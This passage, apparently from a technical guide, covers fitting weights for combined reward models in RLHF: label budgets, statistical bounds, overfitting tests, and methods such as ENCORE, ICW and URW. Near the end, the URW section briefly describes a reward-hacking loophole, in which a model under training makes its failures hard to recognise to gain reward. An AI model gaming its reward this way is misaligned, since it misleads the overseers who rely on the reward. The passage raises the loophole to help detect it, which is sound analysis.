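| Preference pairs | Clearly fewer than the pairs | Logistic regression on differences, no intercept, ridge penalty |
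| Rankings made by written rules, to correct a reward model | A few dozen | Hinge loss with the reward model's coefficient fixed |
| A few correct answers for checking graders | Votes on the same question by fairly independent graders | Smoothed log-odds weights |
| Ratings or pairs, about as many as the signals or fewer | Many, with much overlap | Merge duplicates, then partial least squares or a strong ridge penalty towards equal weights |
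| Pairs from prompts that call for different behaviour | A few that change direction between prompt types | Separate weights by prompt type, or a few interaction terms |
| Thousands of ratings or pairs | Dozens, with suspected thresholds or interactions | Logistic regression or least squares first, then boosted trees if they do better on held-out prompts |
| Dozens of detailed questionnaires from each rater | About ten | Rater intercepts first, then a network with rater adjustments |

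## Deciding how many human judgments to collect

Without shrinkage, fitting a combined reward takes roughly ten ratings or 25 preference pairs per weight. Checking the fitted reward takes a few hundred more pairs, regardless of the number of weights. A team can fit the weights with far fewer labels if it shrinks them, merges signals or starts from signals that already predict human choices well.

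### The error that fitting adds

Suppose people rate n responses, and each rating is the best possible weighted sum of d signals plus random noise with variance σ². The noise covers inconsistent raters as well as anything the signals miss. Least squares partly fits this noise, so the weights come out slightly wrong. If X is the table of signals, with one row per response, the errors in the weights have the covariance matrix

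σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹

If new responses resemble the rated ones, XᵀX is about nΣ, where Σ holds the average products of the signals. The predicted score of a new response with signals s then has an expected squared error of σ²·sᵀΣ⁻¹s/n. Over many responses, sᵀΣ⁻¹s averages d, which leaves

added error ≈ σ²d/n

So 20 weights and 100 ratings add about 0.2σ². This approximation is too low when n is close to d. For normally distributed signals, the exact figure is σ²d/(n − d − 1), which is 0.25σ² for 100 ratings and 2.2σ² for 30.

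This error is easier to judge as the share of pairs it misorders. Suppose the signals are independent and normally distributed, and the best weights explain half the variance in the ratings. Then 20 weights fitted to 100 ratings order about 13% of random pairs differently from the best weights. With 400 ratings the share is 7%, and with 1,600 it is 3.5%, so halving it takes four times as many ratings. Most of the misordered pairs have similar combined rewards.

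The formula also shows whether to rate more responses or to collect more ratings of each one. Suppose σ² = 1, of which 0.6 comes from inconsistent raters and 0.4 from qualities that the signals don't measure. If three people rate each of 100 responses, averaging reduces the noise to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and fitting 20 weights adds an error of 0.12. If one person rates each of 300 responses, the noise stays at 1, but fitting the weights adds only 0.07. For the same number of ratings, rating new responses therefore gives a more accurate fit. Repeated ratings are still useful for measuring how much raters disagree.

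A preference pair carries less information than a rating. In logistic regression, fitting d weights to n pairs raises the average log loss on new pairs by about d/(2n), so 20 weights and 100 pairs add 0.1. That is a lot. Predicting 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69, and if people choose the better response 70% of the time, perfect predictions give 0.61. The fitting error is larger than the whole gain of 0.08. With 500 pairs, or 25 per weight, it falls to 0.02, a quarter of the gain. (The ranking may be useful well before that, because log loss also punishes overconfident probabilities.)

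### When equal weights cost less

Equal weights have almost no estimation error, since there is at most one common scale to fit, but they add bias by ignoring real differences between signals. For example, suppose there are 20 independent z-scored signals, and the best weights are 0.3 for ten and 0.1 for the other ten. Equal weights of 0.2 are off by 0.1 on every signal, which adds a squared error of 20 × 0.1² = 0.2. With σ² = 1, fitting the weights to n ratings adds 20/n. Fitting therefore needs more than about 100 ratings to be more accurate than equal weights, even though half the signals should have three times the weight of the rest. If the best weights are 0.25 and 0.15, it needs more than 400.

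Equal weights do even better when the signals overlap. If every pair of signals has a correlation of 0.5, the mistakes in the weights partly cancel, which halves the bias and doubles the break-even point to 200 ratings. Giving a signal's weight the wrong sign increases the bias much more. If the best weight is −0.2 and the signal gets +0.2, that mistake alone adds 0.16, nearly as much as all the others in the first example combined.

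Near the break-even point, weights between the equal and fitted weights are better than either. With 100 ratings in the first example, equal weights and fitted weights each add an error of 0.2. Weights halfway between them add a quarter of each error, or 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 in total. Shrinking the fitted weights towards equal weights produces these intermediate weights.

### A bound for preference pairs

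For preference pairs, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound with the same dependence on d and n. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with true weights w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the fitted weights ŵ satisfy

‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²)

The left-hand side is essentially the typical error in the predicted reward gap over the pairs in the dataset. The other terms are:

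- δ is the chance that the bound fails. For 5%, log(1/δ) is 3, so 95% confidence costs as much as three extra weights.
- γ is 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)), where L limits the size of the signals and B the size of the weights. It equals p(1 − p) for a pair with a reward gap of LB, which is small when the outcome is nearly certain.
- λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. It can be zero if the pairs test every combination of weights.
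- C is a constant without a stated value.

Because of C, the bound can't be used to calculate how many judgments to collect. It does confirm that the squared error is proportional to d/n. It is also very pessimistic for large rewards, since raising LB from 0 to 5 multiplies the required n by about 1,400.

The same analysis applies when people rank several responses at once. A team can split each ranking into pairs and fit as usual, but n in the bound is then the number of rankings. A ranking of four responses makes six pairs but counts as one judgment, not six. Fitting the whole ranking with one loss function is more efficient in large samples.

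A large n doesn't help with responses that the pairs barely cover. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a case with four possible responses where picking the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons. A rarely compared response can get too high a fitted reward by luck and then be picked. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty before choosing makes the loss shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Some of the comparisons should therefore cover the unusual responses that training might favour.

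### Seven graders on four benchmarks

Zhu, Xie and Rao measured how the error falls as the number of labels grows. Their seven graders were DeepSeek V4 Flash and six smaller models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. RewardBench and LLMBar supplied pairs with a known better response, Arena100K supplied votes by chatbot users, and SummEval supplied human ratings of how coherent a summary is. The team fitted each method to between 20 and 800 labels and repeated the fits on 30 random splits.

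The best of several simple methods was then chosen using a separate set of labels. The methods included a recalibrated average, weights based on each grader's accuracy, ridge regression, and logistic regression. The error is the mean squared difference between prediction and label, so predicting 50% for every pair would give 0.25.

| Benchmark | Labels for fitting | Error with fewest labels | Error with most labels | Measured fall | Fall predicted by σ²d/n |
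|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 to 800 | 0.0238 | 0.0225 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| LLMBar | 20 to 300 | 0.2285 | 0.1857 | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| SummEval | 32 to 800 | 0.0511 | 0.0435 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Arena100K | 50 to 400 | 0.2383 | 0.2324 | 0.006 | 0.028 |

The last column is calculated for seven weights, with σ² set to the error measured with the most labels. The calculation explains why extra labels helped much less on RewardBench than on LLMBar. The combined graders got 97% of pairs right on RewardBench, which leaves little noise to distort the weights, but only 72% on LLMBar. The formula overestimates the drop in error on all four benchmarks, most of all on Arena100K, probably because the selection step could fall back on methods that fit the labels less closely.

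The paper's budget-by-budget comparison with output tables gives slightly different errors for the simple methods. In that comparison, their error on LLMBar falls from 0.2212 to 0.1826, while their error on RewardBench does not improve (0.0219 with 50 labels and 0.0227 with 800). The tables had lower error than the simple methods in four of 20 settings, all on SummEval and Arena100K and all by small margins. On LLMBar, the table had a higher error with 300 labels than the simple methods had with 100.

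The labels for fitting are only part of the cost. The team also spent labels on ranking the graders, to decide which to include first, and on choosing among the fitted methods:

| Benchmark | Selection | Fitting | Validation | Total | Distinct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 300 | 50–800 | 300 | 650–1,400 | 325–700 |
| LLMBar | 100 | 20–300 | 100 | 220–500 | 110–250 |
| SummEval | 192 | 32–800 | 192 | 416–1,184 | 416–1,184 |
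| Arena100K | 200 | 50–400 | 200 | 450–800 | 225–400 |

The last column is lower for the three pairwise benchmarks because the team entered every pair in both orders. The LLMBar result for "20 labels" therefore comes from about 110 distinct judgments, and the team used only ten of them to fit the weights.

Zhu, Xie and Rao suggest dividing a moderate budget 1:2:1 between selection, fitting and validation, but the exact ratio made little difference in their test. With the total fixed, they also tried 1:1:1, 1:3:1 and 1:1:2, and the errors on any one benchmark differed by at most 0.002. For the simple methods, choosing how many graders to include didn't help, since using all seven was at least as good on every benchmark. A team with a settled list of signals can probably skip selection and use those labels for fitting.

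Validation needs fewer labels when there are fewer methods to choose from. In the paper's bound, the loss from picking the wrong method grows with √(log m / v), for m methods and v validation labels. By that measure, choosing among 42 methods with 100 labels is about as risky as choosing among three with 29.

With very few labels, it is better to choose a method in advance. A separate test used only 16 or 64 labels for everything except the final evaluation. With 16 labels, the default methods had errors of 0.260 on LLMBar and 0.267 on Arena100K, worse than always predicting 50%. With 64, the errors fell to 0.205 and 0.240. With 64 labels, using cross-validation to choose another method gave higher errors than keeping the default on all four benchmarks.

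### AutoMetrics and the figure of 80 labels

Ryan and colleagues conclude that about 80 human ratings are enough for AutoMetrics, which builds an automatic score for a new task. A language model uses a task description and some human feedback to write 17 graders: ten for single criteria, five with detailed rubrics, one with worked examples and one with an automatically tuned prompt. The system searches these graders and a bank of 48 existing metrics for 30 candidates. It fits partial least squares to all 30, keeps the five with the largest weights and fits again, then drops any of its own graders that got a negative weight.

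The researchers tested the system on five tasks. With Qwen3-32B as the grader, the rank correlation with human judgments ranged from 0.145, for whether programmers accepted suggested code, to 0.382, for approval of product descriptions. If there were no ties, the score ordered 57% and 69% of pairs the same way people did. The system beat every baseline on every task, but its lead was small on chatbot helpfulness, where it scored 0.342 and simply prompting the same model for a verdict scored 0.334.

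The figure of 80 comes from the three larger datasets. Ryan and colleagues fitted the system to 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 ratings, and on two of the datasets also to 320 and 640. The correlation levelled off after about 80 ratings on all three. With fewer ratings, results varied a lot between samples.

This plateau may reflect the method more than human judgments. Single-score partial least squares ignores overlap between signals, and more data can't change that. The researchers acknowledge that a more sophisticated method might benefit from more ratings. On LLMBar, regressions on just seven graders were still improving at 300 labels, or 150 distinct comparisons, so 80 is not a safe general figure.

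Choosing five signals from 30 also risks picking some that match the ratings only by chance. With 80 ratings, a useless signal has a 5% chance of showing a correlation beyond ±0.22, so one or two out of 30 useless signals would look promising. With 20 ratings, the threshold is ±0.44. This is probably why the system did better without the bank of existing metrics on the code task with 10 or 20 ratings. By default, the system leaves the bank out when it has fewer than 80 ratings.

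The results are least certain on the smallest datasets, which had 57 product descriptions and 37 travel plans for fitting. For travel plans, the correlation was 0.365 ± 0.08 with Qwen3-32B but −0.034 ± 0.17 with GPT-4o-mini. These intervals reflect only the variation over five runs. The dataset has 72 plans, which leaves at most 35 for testing. With 35 items, sampling alone gives a rank correlation a margin of about ±0.23.

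Ryan and colleagues also used the score to improve an airline-booking agent. They ran the agent eight times on each of 25 tasks, recorded whether each attempt succeeded, and fitted the weights to those 200 outcomes. Two of the five selected graders got negative weights and were dropped, leaving three in the final score. An optimiser then rewrote the agent's prompt to raise this score. On 25 other tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 60% to 72% ± 6, compared with 68% ± 11 when the optimiser used the true outcomes instead.

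That is encouraging, but the labels were automatic success checks rather than human judgments, and nobody trained the model's weights. The 200 outcomes carry less information than 200 independent labels because they come from 25 tasks. The researchers warn that adding more data from so few sources can produce metrics that reflect quirks of the dataset.

### Getting by with a few dozen answers

A few dozen human labels can be enough if there are few numbers to estimate. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) recalibrated the scores of six graders, one at a time. For a five-point scale, their model estimates one weight for the grader's score and four thresholds between ratings. They tried 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 human labels. Averaged over the graders, the recalibrated predictions matched human judgments better than the raw ones did on both datasets. They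 left out extra signals, such as length, because these are hard to use with a small training set. The study covered only evaluation and did not train a model on the recalibrated scores.

Personalisation methods need only a few answers from each new user because they first learn the signals from other people. Shenfeld and colleagues start from a table with one row per user and one column per response pair, recording which response each user preferred. They split it into two smaller tables, one with a few weights for each user and one with a few base rewards for each pair. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for approximating a large table by the product of two small ones, gives a starting point, and maximum likelihood then refines both tables. With five answers from a new simulated user, the method predicted that user's choices better than a standard reward model did.

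Other papers that use this design also report needing fewer human judgments. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes fitting a new user's weights from a few dozen ranked pairs, and *LoRe* (2025) reports better predictions than its baselines for unseen users, using little data from each.

Fitting error depends on d/n, the ratio of weights to labels, so replacing 40 signals with five base rewards gives the same error with one-eighth as many labels. Base rewards also capture the qualities on which earlier users disagreed, which makes a new person's answers more informative than they would be with signals that hardly vary or duplicate each other.

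Earlier users still had to supply labels, though. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, the error bound depends on the number of raters as well as the number of examples. A team could learn base rewards from an old preference dataset and fit only the weights to its gold set. But if the team has a new policy on medical advice, for example, and nothing in the old data reflects that policy, no weighting of the base rewards will express it.

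Base rewards are also harder to inspect than rule checks. A weight of 2 on the third base reward has no fixed meaning, because we could replace the base rewards with mixtures of them and adjust the weights to match without changing any predictions.

Even when the predictions are good, the individual weights can be imprecise. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for giving each user a single set of weights with no measure of uncertainty. The information formula supports this criticism. A pair that differs by 1 on a base reward contributes at most 0.25 to the information, so 15 such pairs leave a 95% margin of at least ±1 on that reward's weight. If the pairs differ by 2, the margin is at least ±0.5.

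### Labels for checking the result

Held-out agreement of p on n pairs has a 95% margin of about

1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the combined reward agrees with human judgments on 85% of 200 test pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,225 pairs. These figures assume independent pairs, so the margin is wider for a test set with many pairs from each prompt.

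The formula works poorly on small test sets. If the reward agrees with people on 17 of 20 pairs, the formula gives an interval of 69% to 101%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, is 64% to 95%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against using bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

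Checking for serious errors requires a different calculation. If the reward ranks the safe response higher in all 100 test pairs, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. To show with 95% confidence that that rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 pairs with no errors.

Comparing two sets of weights can take far more pairs than fitting them. Suppose the new weights are right and the old ones wrong on 6% of pairs, and the reverse is true on 4%, so the new weights are more accurate by 2 percentage points. On n pairs, the 95% margin of error on the measured gain is about 1.96·√(0.10/n), which equals 2 points when n is about 960. With that many pairs, the measured gain has only about a 50% chance of being statistically significant, because it will fall below the true gain about half the time. For an 80% chance, the team needs about 1,950 pairs.

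Only about 195 of those 1,950 pairs need human judgments. You can score every pair automatically with both sets of weights, and on about 1,755 pairs both will give the same response the higher score. Those pairs can't affect the comparison, whichever response people prefer. Judgments on the rest show which weights are better and by how much, but not how often either set matches human judgments overall.

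Grader models can also reduce the number of human labels needed to measure overall agreement. In prediction-powered inference, a grader judges many items and people judge a random subset, which is used to estimate the grader's bias and subtract it. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that this is worthwhile if the squared correlation between grader and human scores is at least 0.4, and that a grader below 0.2 is too poor to use. At 0.4, with unlimited grader scores, the method would save at most 40% of the human labels, so at best 120 labels would give as precise an estimate as 200 without the grader.

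### A budget by purpose

Suppose a team has 20 signals and can collect 300 preference pairs. At 25 pairs per weight, it would need 500 pairs for fitting alone. The team could merge the signals into eight, fit their weights on 200 pairs and keep 100 for the final test. If the agreement rate were 85%, that test would measure it to within 7 percentage points. Alternatively, the team could keep all 20 signals and shrink their weights strongly towards equal values, with the amount of shrinkage fixed in advance.

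In the table below, the measured figures come from particular systems and the calculated ones from the formulas above, without shrinkage.

| Purpose | Signals | Judgments | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate one grader | 1 | 20–320 ratings or comparisons | Measured |
| Fit one person's weights on learned base rewards | A few | 15 chosen pairs to a few dozen pairs | Measured, partly with simulated users |
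| Weight graders that are already accurate (RewardBench) | 7 | About 25 pairs, plus validation | Measured |
| Weight graders on a harder task (LLMBar) | 7 | 150 pairs or more, plus validation | Measured |
| Choose and weight five signals | 30 candidates | About 80 ratings | Measured |
| Fit OpenAI's weights for one response type | 18–23 | About 300 prompts, no human rankings | Measured |
| Fit to ratings, adding 0.1σ² of error | 5 / 20 / 40 | 50 / 200 / 400 ratings | Calculated |
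| Fit to pairs, adding 0.02 to the log loss | 5 / 20 / 40 | 125 / 500 / 1,000 pairs | Calculated |
| Measure 85% agreement to within 5 points | Any | 200 pairs | Calculated |
| Measure 85% agreement to within 2 points | Any | 1,225 pairs | Calculated |
| Detect a 2-point gain with 80% probability, labelling every pair | Any | 1,950 pairs | Calculated |
| Detect the same gain, labelling only disagreements | Any | 195 of 1,950 pairs | Calculated |
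| Show that an error rate is below 1% | Any | 300 pairs without an error | Calculated |

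## Detecting overfitted weights and choosing a fallback

Weights overfit when they match accidents of the gold set, such as a careless label or an odd batch of prompts, and therefore do worse on new responses. Even a sum with only 20 weights can overfit 100 preference pairs, because the pairs contain little information and a team usually also uses them to choose the signals, the penalty and the scaling.

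### How a few weights overfit

Correlated signals cause much of the trouble. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a dataset of about 21,000 responses that annotators rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943. Suppose two z-scored signals have that correlation, r, and each deserves a weight of 0.3 in predicting an overall rating with a noise variance of 1. With n ratings, the standard error of each fitted weight is

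1 / √(n(1 − r²))

With 100 ratings, each weight has a standard error of 0.30, compared with 0.10 if the two signals were uncorrelated. Each weight has a 16% chance of coming out negative, and the two are almost never negative together, so about one fit in three gives a negative weight to a quality that people value. Held-out agreement can still look fine in those fits because the sum of the weights is much more precise (0.6, with a standard error of 0.10). Reducing the standard error of each weight to 0.10 would take nine times as many ratings.

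Overfitting is harder to notice when it comes from choosing the signals with the same ratings used to fit the weights. Suppose a team has 80 ratings and 100 candidate signals, all worthless, and keeps the five that correlate most strongly with the ratings. Those five will explain about a third of the variance in the ratings by chance. Cross-validation doesn't expose this if the team refits only the weights in each round. It would still estimate that the signals explain about a quarter of the variance, because the held-out ratings were already used to choose them.

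Trying many settings has a similar effect. If 20 settings all have a true agreement of 80% and a team tests each on 100 pairs, the best will appear to reach about 87%. This assumes independent errors. Similar settings have similar errors, so the real bias is smaller. The choice of setting can matter a good deal. *MatrixReward* (2026) merges two sets of weights for the criteria in a rubric, and its average over four benchmarks ranged from 59.98 to 63.02 depending on the merging rule. The rule with the best average was not the best on every benchmark, so picking the best rule separately for each benchmark would have made the results look even better.

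### Weights tuned on the benchmark

The weights that NVIDIA used with its HelpSteer2 reward models are a well-documented case of tuning on a benchmark. The models output a separate score for each of the five attributes. To train chatbots, the team combined three of them:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Wang and colleagues chose these weights because they best separated the chosen from the rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. On the same benchmark, which has 2,985 pairs, they report accuracies of 88.8% for the smaller reward model and 92.0% for the larger. Measuring accuracy this way requires a single score per response, and the main text doesn't specify which weights produced it. If the team used the weights chosen on RewardBench, or tuned others in the same way, RewardBench was not a held-out test. Li and colleagues cite this work when they warn that searching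 for weights on a benchmark risks data leakage.

The leak probably did little harm by letting the weights fit noise, since there are only three weights and 2,985 pairs. A bigger concern is that the weights may suit RewardBench's particular mix of prompts, which would make the score a poorer guide to performance on other prompts. The team evaluated the chatbots trained with these weights on other benchmarks, but it also used one of those benchmarks, MT-Bench, to choose which training checkpoint to keep.

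### Tests for overfitting

The simplest test for overfitting compares log loss on the fitting pairs with log loss on held-out pairs. For logistic regression without a penalty, the expected gap is about d/n for d weights and n fitting pairs, or 0.1 for 20 weights and 200 pairs. Log loss is better for this test than agreement, which has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on 100 held-out pairs.

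One can check whether individual weights are stable by drawing prompts at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, refitting, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. A weight's sign is fairly certain if it is positive in 98% of the fits, but not if it is positive in only 60%. All the pairs from one prompt have to stay together, or the weights will look more stable than they are.

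Nested cross-validation keeps the choice of settings from inflating the test score. Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts into, say, five parts, fits on four and tests on the fifth, in rotation. If a team tries 20 penalties this way and reports the best score, that score is too high because the team used the same test results to choose the penalty. In the nested version, the team chooses the penalty again in each rotation by running a second cross-validation within the four fitting parts, and uses the fifth part only for testing.

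Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) use this procedure in *PReMISE* to measure how well a list of criteria predicts preferences. They had a language model score both responses in 1,000 pairs from each of four datasets, fitted a penalised logistic regression to the score differences, and set aside 250 more pairs. But nesting protected only the choice of penalty. Their method also discovers criteria from preference pairs, and testing on those same pairs would bring back the problem of the 100 worthless signals. So they used 3,000 different pairs for their main test, in which a language model reads the criteria and picks a winner.

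A team can test the whole procedure by replacing the human labels with random ones. For each pair, a coin toss decides which response counts as preferred, and the team reruns everything, including the choice of signals and settings. With 20 weights, least squares will match about 69% of the coin tosses on 100 fitting pairs, 63% on 200 and 58% on 500. With only 40 pairs, there is a 50% chance that some set of weights matches every toss. So 70% agreement with the human labels on 100 fitting pairs would be almost no evidence that the weights capture human preferences. On held-out pairs, agreement with the coin tosses should average 50%.

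A related control keeps the real labels but assigns the fitted weights to the wrong signals. *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (2026) did this with weights for merging neural networks. Averaged over ten random reassignments, the gain over equal weights disappeared in all six settings, so it had depended on which tasks got the large weights. For a combined reward, this control makes sense only if the signals share a scale and a direction.

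| Test | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting against held-out log loss | Gap of about d/n | Ordinary estimation error |
| | Much larger gap | Signals chosen on the fitting pairs, or held-out prompts of a different kind |
| | No gap, although d/n is large | The same prompts, or near-copies, in both sets |
| | Small gap, low agreement on both | Missing signals, or raters who disagree |
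| Resampled prompts | Two weights trade signs but their sum is stable | Redundant signals |
| | One weight changes sign by itself | Too little evidence about that signal |
| | Stable but unexpected sign | A real preference, a faulty grader or overlap with another signal |
| Nested cross-validation | Clearly lower score than ordinary cross-validation | The choice of settings fitted noise |
| Shuffled labels | Held-out agreement consistently above 50% | A leak somewhere in the procedure |
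| | Fitting agreement about as high as with real labels | Too few pairs for the number of weights, or uninformative signals |
| Reassigned weights | Held-out agreement as high as with the fitted weights | The fit has not found which signals matter |

### The case for equal weights

Robyn Dawes made the classic case for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes called a linear model "improper" if its weights come from anything other than a fit to the outcome. One example is to standardise the variables, give each the right sign and add them up. In one study that Dawes reviewed, researchers predicted the grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures. Predictions from regression weights had a correlation of 0.69 with the grades used for fitting, but only 0.57 with the grades of new students. Equal weights reached 0.60.

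Regression did outperform equal weights when there was more data. In a study that used 11 personality scales to distinguish neurosis from psychosis in 861 patients, regression reached 0.46 on new cases, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. That study had about 78 cases per weight, compared with nine in the study of grades.

Economists have found the same pattern with forecasts. A simple average of several forecasts often does as well on new data as an average with the best weights computed from past errors, or better. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis later attributed it to error in estimating the weights, which can increase forecast error by more than the best weights would reduce it.

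Suppose two forecasts have independent errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2. The best weights, 0.59 and 0.41, give an error variance of 0.59, while equal weights give 0.61. Fitting could reduce the variance by at most 3%, and a few dozen past forecasts would not determine the weights well enough to be sure of that reduction.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) found something similar with grader models. The experiments combined ratings from panels of five graders, using no human labels to set the weights, and compared the results with human ratings. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates a table of errors for each grader, with 25 cells on a five-point scale. On random panels with only 50 items to rate, it did worse than a plain average on all three benchmarks, but with 200 items it roughly matched the average.

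| Rank correlation with human ratings, random panels | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | Ahn's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 50 items | 0.510 | 0.501 | 0.518 |
| Dialogue, 50 items | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.718 |
| Translation, 50 items | 0.442 | 0.423 | 0.442 |
| Summaries, 200 items | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.547 |
| Dialogue, 200 items | 0.703 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Translation, 200 items | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.429 |

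Ahn's own method needs only five numbers per grader on the same scale: one for reliability and four for how the grader uses it. The method shrinks the reliability of uninformative graders towards zero. It never did worse than the average in these tests, but its largest gain over the average was 0.008.

### Where equal weights fail

Equal weights work badly when some signals are much less accurate than others. If the two forecasts have error standard deviations of 1 and 3, equal weights give an error variance of 2.5. Using the better forecast alone gives 1.0, and the best weights give 0.9.

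For graders that score the same quality, Ahn offers a way to detect this without human labels. One computes each grader's average rank correlation with the other graders, then divides the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. Across 60 random panels, higher values were associated with larger gains over the plain average (rank correlations of 0.73 on summaries and 0.61 on dialogue). The statistic is unsuitable for signals that measure different things, because a check for disallowed content may correlate little with clarity scores and still be the most important signal in the sum.

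Getting a weight's sign wrong does more harm than getting its size wrong. Suppose five independent signals deserve equal weights. Weighting them 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 produces a total that still correlates at 0.94 with the ideal one, but keeping the weights equal and reversing one sign reduces the correlation to 0.6. Dawes's result depends on correct signs, so a team that uses equal weights still needs enough labels, or a clear enough policy, to determine them.

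Near-duplicate signals are the other common problem, but merging them solves it without any fitting.

### Weights that need few or no human labels

Several recent methods choose weights without fitting them to human verdicts on overall quality. In ENCORE, Li and colleagues use the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is highest when the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. They had a language model rate 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, and found that rules with higher entropy predicted human choices less accurately. Each rule therefore gets a weight proportional to

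e^(−H/τ)

where H is the entropy and τ is 2 by default. On a five-point scale H is at most 1.61, so no weight can be more than 2.24 times another. In effect, these are equal weights with a mild correction.

On RewardBench's safety tasks, ENCORE scored 88.5%, against 85.5% for equal weights. With a different base model, it scored 83.1% against 77.7%. But random weights also beat equal weights with that model, scoring 80.6%, so part of ENCORE's lead there may come from a poor baseline.

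The theory behind the method is also weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues prove that a rule gets little weight in a Bradley–Terry fit if it doesn't rate better responses higher, and they treat high-entropy rules as rules of this kind. But a yes-or-no check that every preferred response passes and every rejected one fails has the highest possible entropy for its scale, yet predicts the preferences perfectly. The link between high entropy and low accuracy is therefore an empirical finding about particular rules and datasets, and a team should check whether it holds for its own signals.

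Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, ask a language model which of two criteria matters more for a given prompt. Their method, ICW, compares every pair of criteria in both orders and counts a preference only if the two answers agree. A preferred criterion should get α times the weight of the other. If the comparisons are consistent with each other, they determine the weights exactly. If they aren't, the method can ask the model to reconsider, and it then computes the weights as the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, a standard way to find a compromise between inconsistent comparisons.

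Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the criteria are a correct answer, a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores 2/3, while a bare "Paris" scores 1/3. If the model judges correctness more important than each of the other criteria and α is 2, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two responses tie. If α is 3, "Paris" scores 0.6 and the wrong answer scores 0.4. The comparisons give only an order of importance, so the size of the difference between the weights depends on α.

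On six benchmarks, ICW ordered pairs correctly 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. Asking the same model for all the weights at once was less reliable, and did slightly worse than equal weights on two benchmarks. Yang and colleagues selected α and the threshold for reconsidering separately for each benchmark, which probably inflates ICW's results a little. However, ICW's average over four benchmarks was higher than the strongest alternative's for every tested α of at least 2.

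They also trained three small language models on the weighted scores. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length:

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

A language model also judges this benchmark, so the gains may partly reflect agreement between models about what matters. ICW assumes that a language model's priorities match those of the people the reward is for. That seems reasonable for facts and headings, but less so for a disputed policy on refusals or for medicine, where the researchers themselves doubt that the model's knowledge is sufficient. Long rubrics also require many comparisons. Twenty criteria need 380 per prompt, or 760 with one round of reconsidering.

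A third method, URW, gives less weight to judgments about which the grader is uncertain (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*). It asks the grader each yes-or-no question in six wordings. If the answers conflict, URW reduces the weight of that judgment by an amount that depends on how often similar conflicts occurred in about 2,000 labelled judgments on single criteria. The method therefore needs labels for checking the grader, but none for overall quality.

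URW improved accuracy over equal weights by 1.5 to 13.4 points across three graders and five benchmarks. Some of this gain came from taking a majority vote over the six wordings. When equal weights used the same voted answers, the gain was 1.3 to 7.7 points. The quality of the criteria mattered far more than the weights. On one benchmark, replacing human-checked criteria with generated ones lowered equal-weight accuracy from 78.0% to 50.1% with the same grader, and URW raised it only to 51.5%.

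A model trained with URW scored 65.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, compared with 55.1% when trained with equal weights. A second model scored 50.0% with URW and 33.3% with equal weights. These questions have known answers, so shared preferences among language models can't explain the gains. But the first gain is about as large as its margin of error because there are so few questions.

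URW assumes that criteria would all matter equally if the grader could judge them equally well. Tone is hard to judge, so it tends to lose weight even if users care about it most. The weights also depend on the response, which may create a loophole in training. If every criterion has a weight of 1, a response that clearly passes three criteria and clearly fails a fourth gets 3/4 = 0.75. If the failure is ambiguous and the fourth criterion's weight falls to 0.2, the response gets 3/3.2 = 0.94. A model could get a higher reward by making its failures hard to recognise. Pan and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

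Methods that infer a grader's reliability from its agreement with other graders have a more basic limit, because scores alone may not distinguish quality from a shared bias. Shin and Sala (2026) prove this in *VoirDire*. If all the graders like both correct answers and long ones, the scores vary with both correctness and length, and nothing in the scores identifies which of the two is quality. Shin and Sala therefore edit responses in ways that should not affect quality, such as adding padding, and reduce the influence of whatever part of the scores changes. On six datasets this improved accuracy over plain averaging by 1.1 to 9.5 points, though they used labelled data to choose the edits and settings. The same edits are also an easy way to check a fitted reward. If padding raises the combined reward, at least one weight or signal needs attention.

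### Remedies, from cheapest to most expensive

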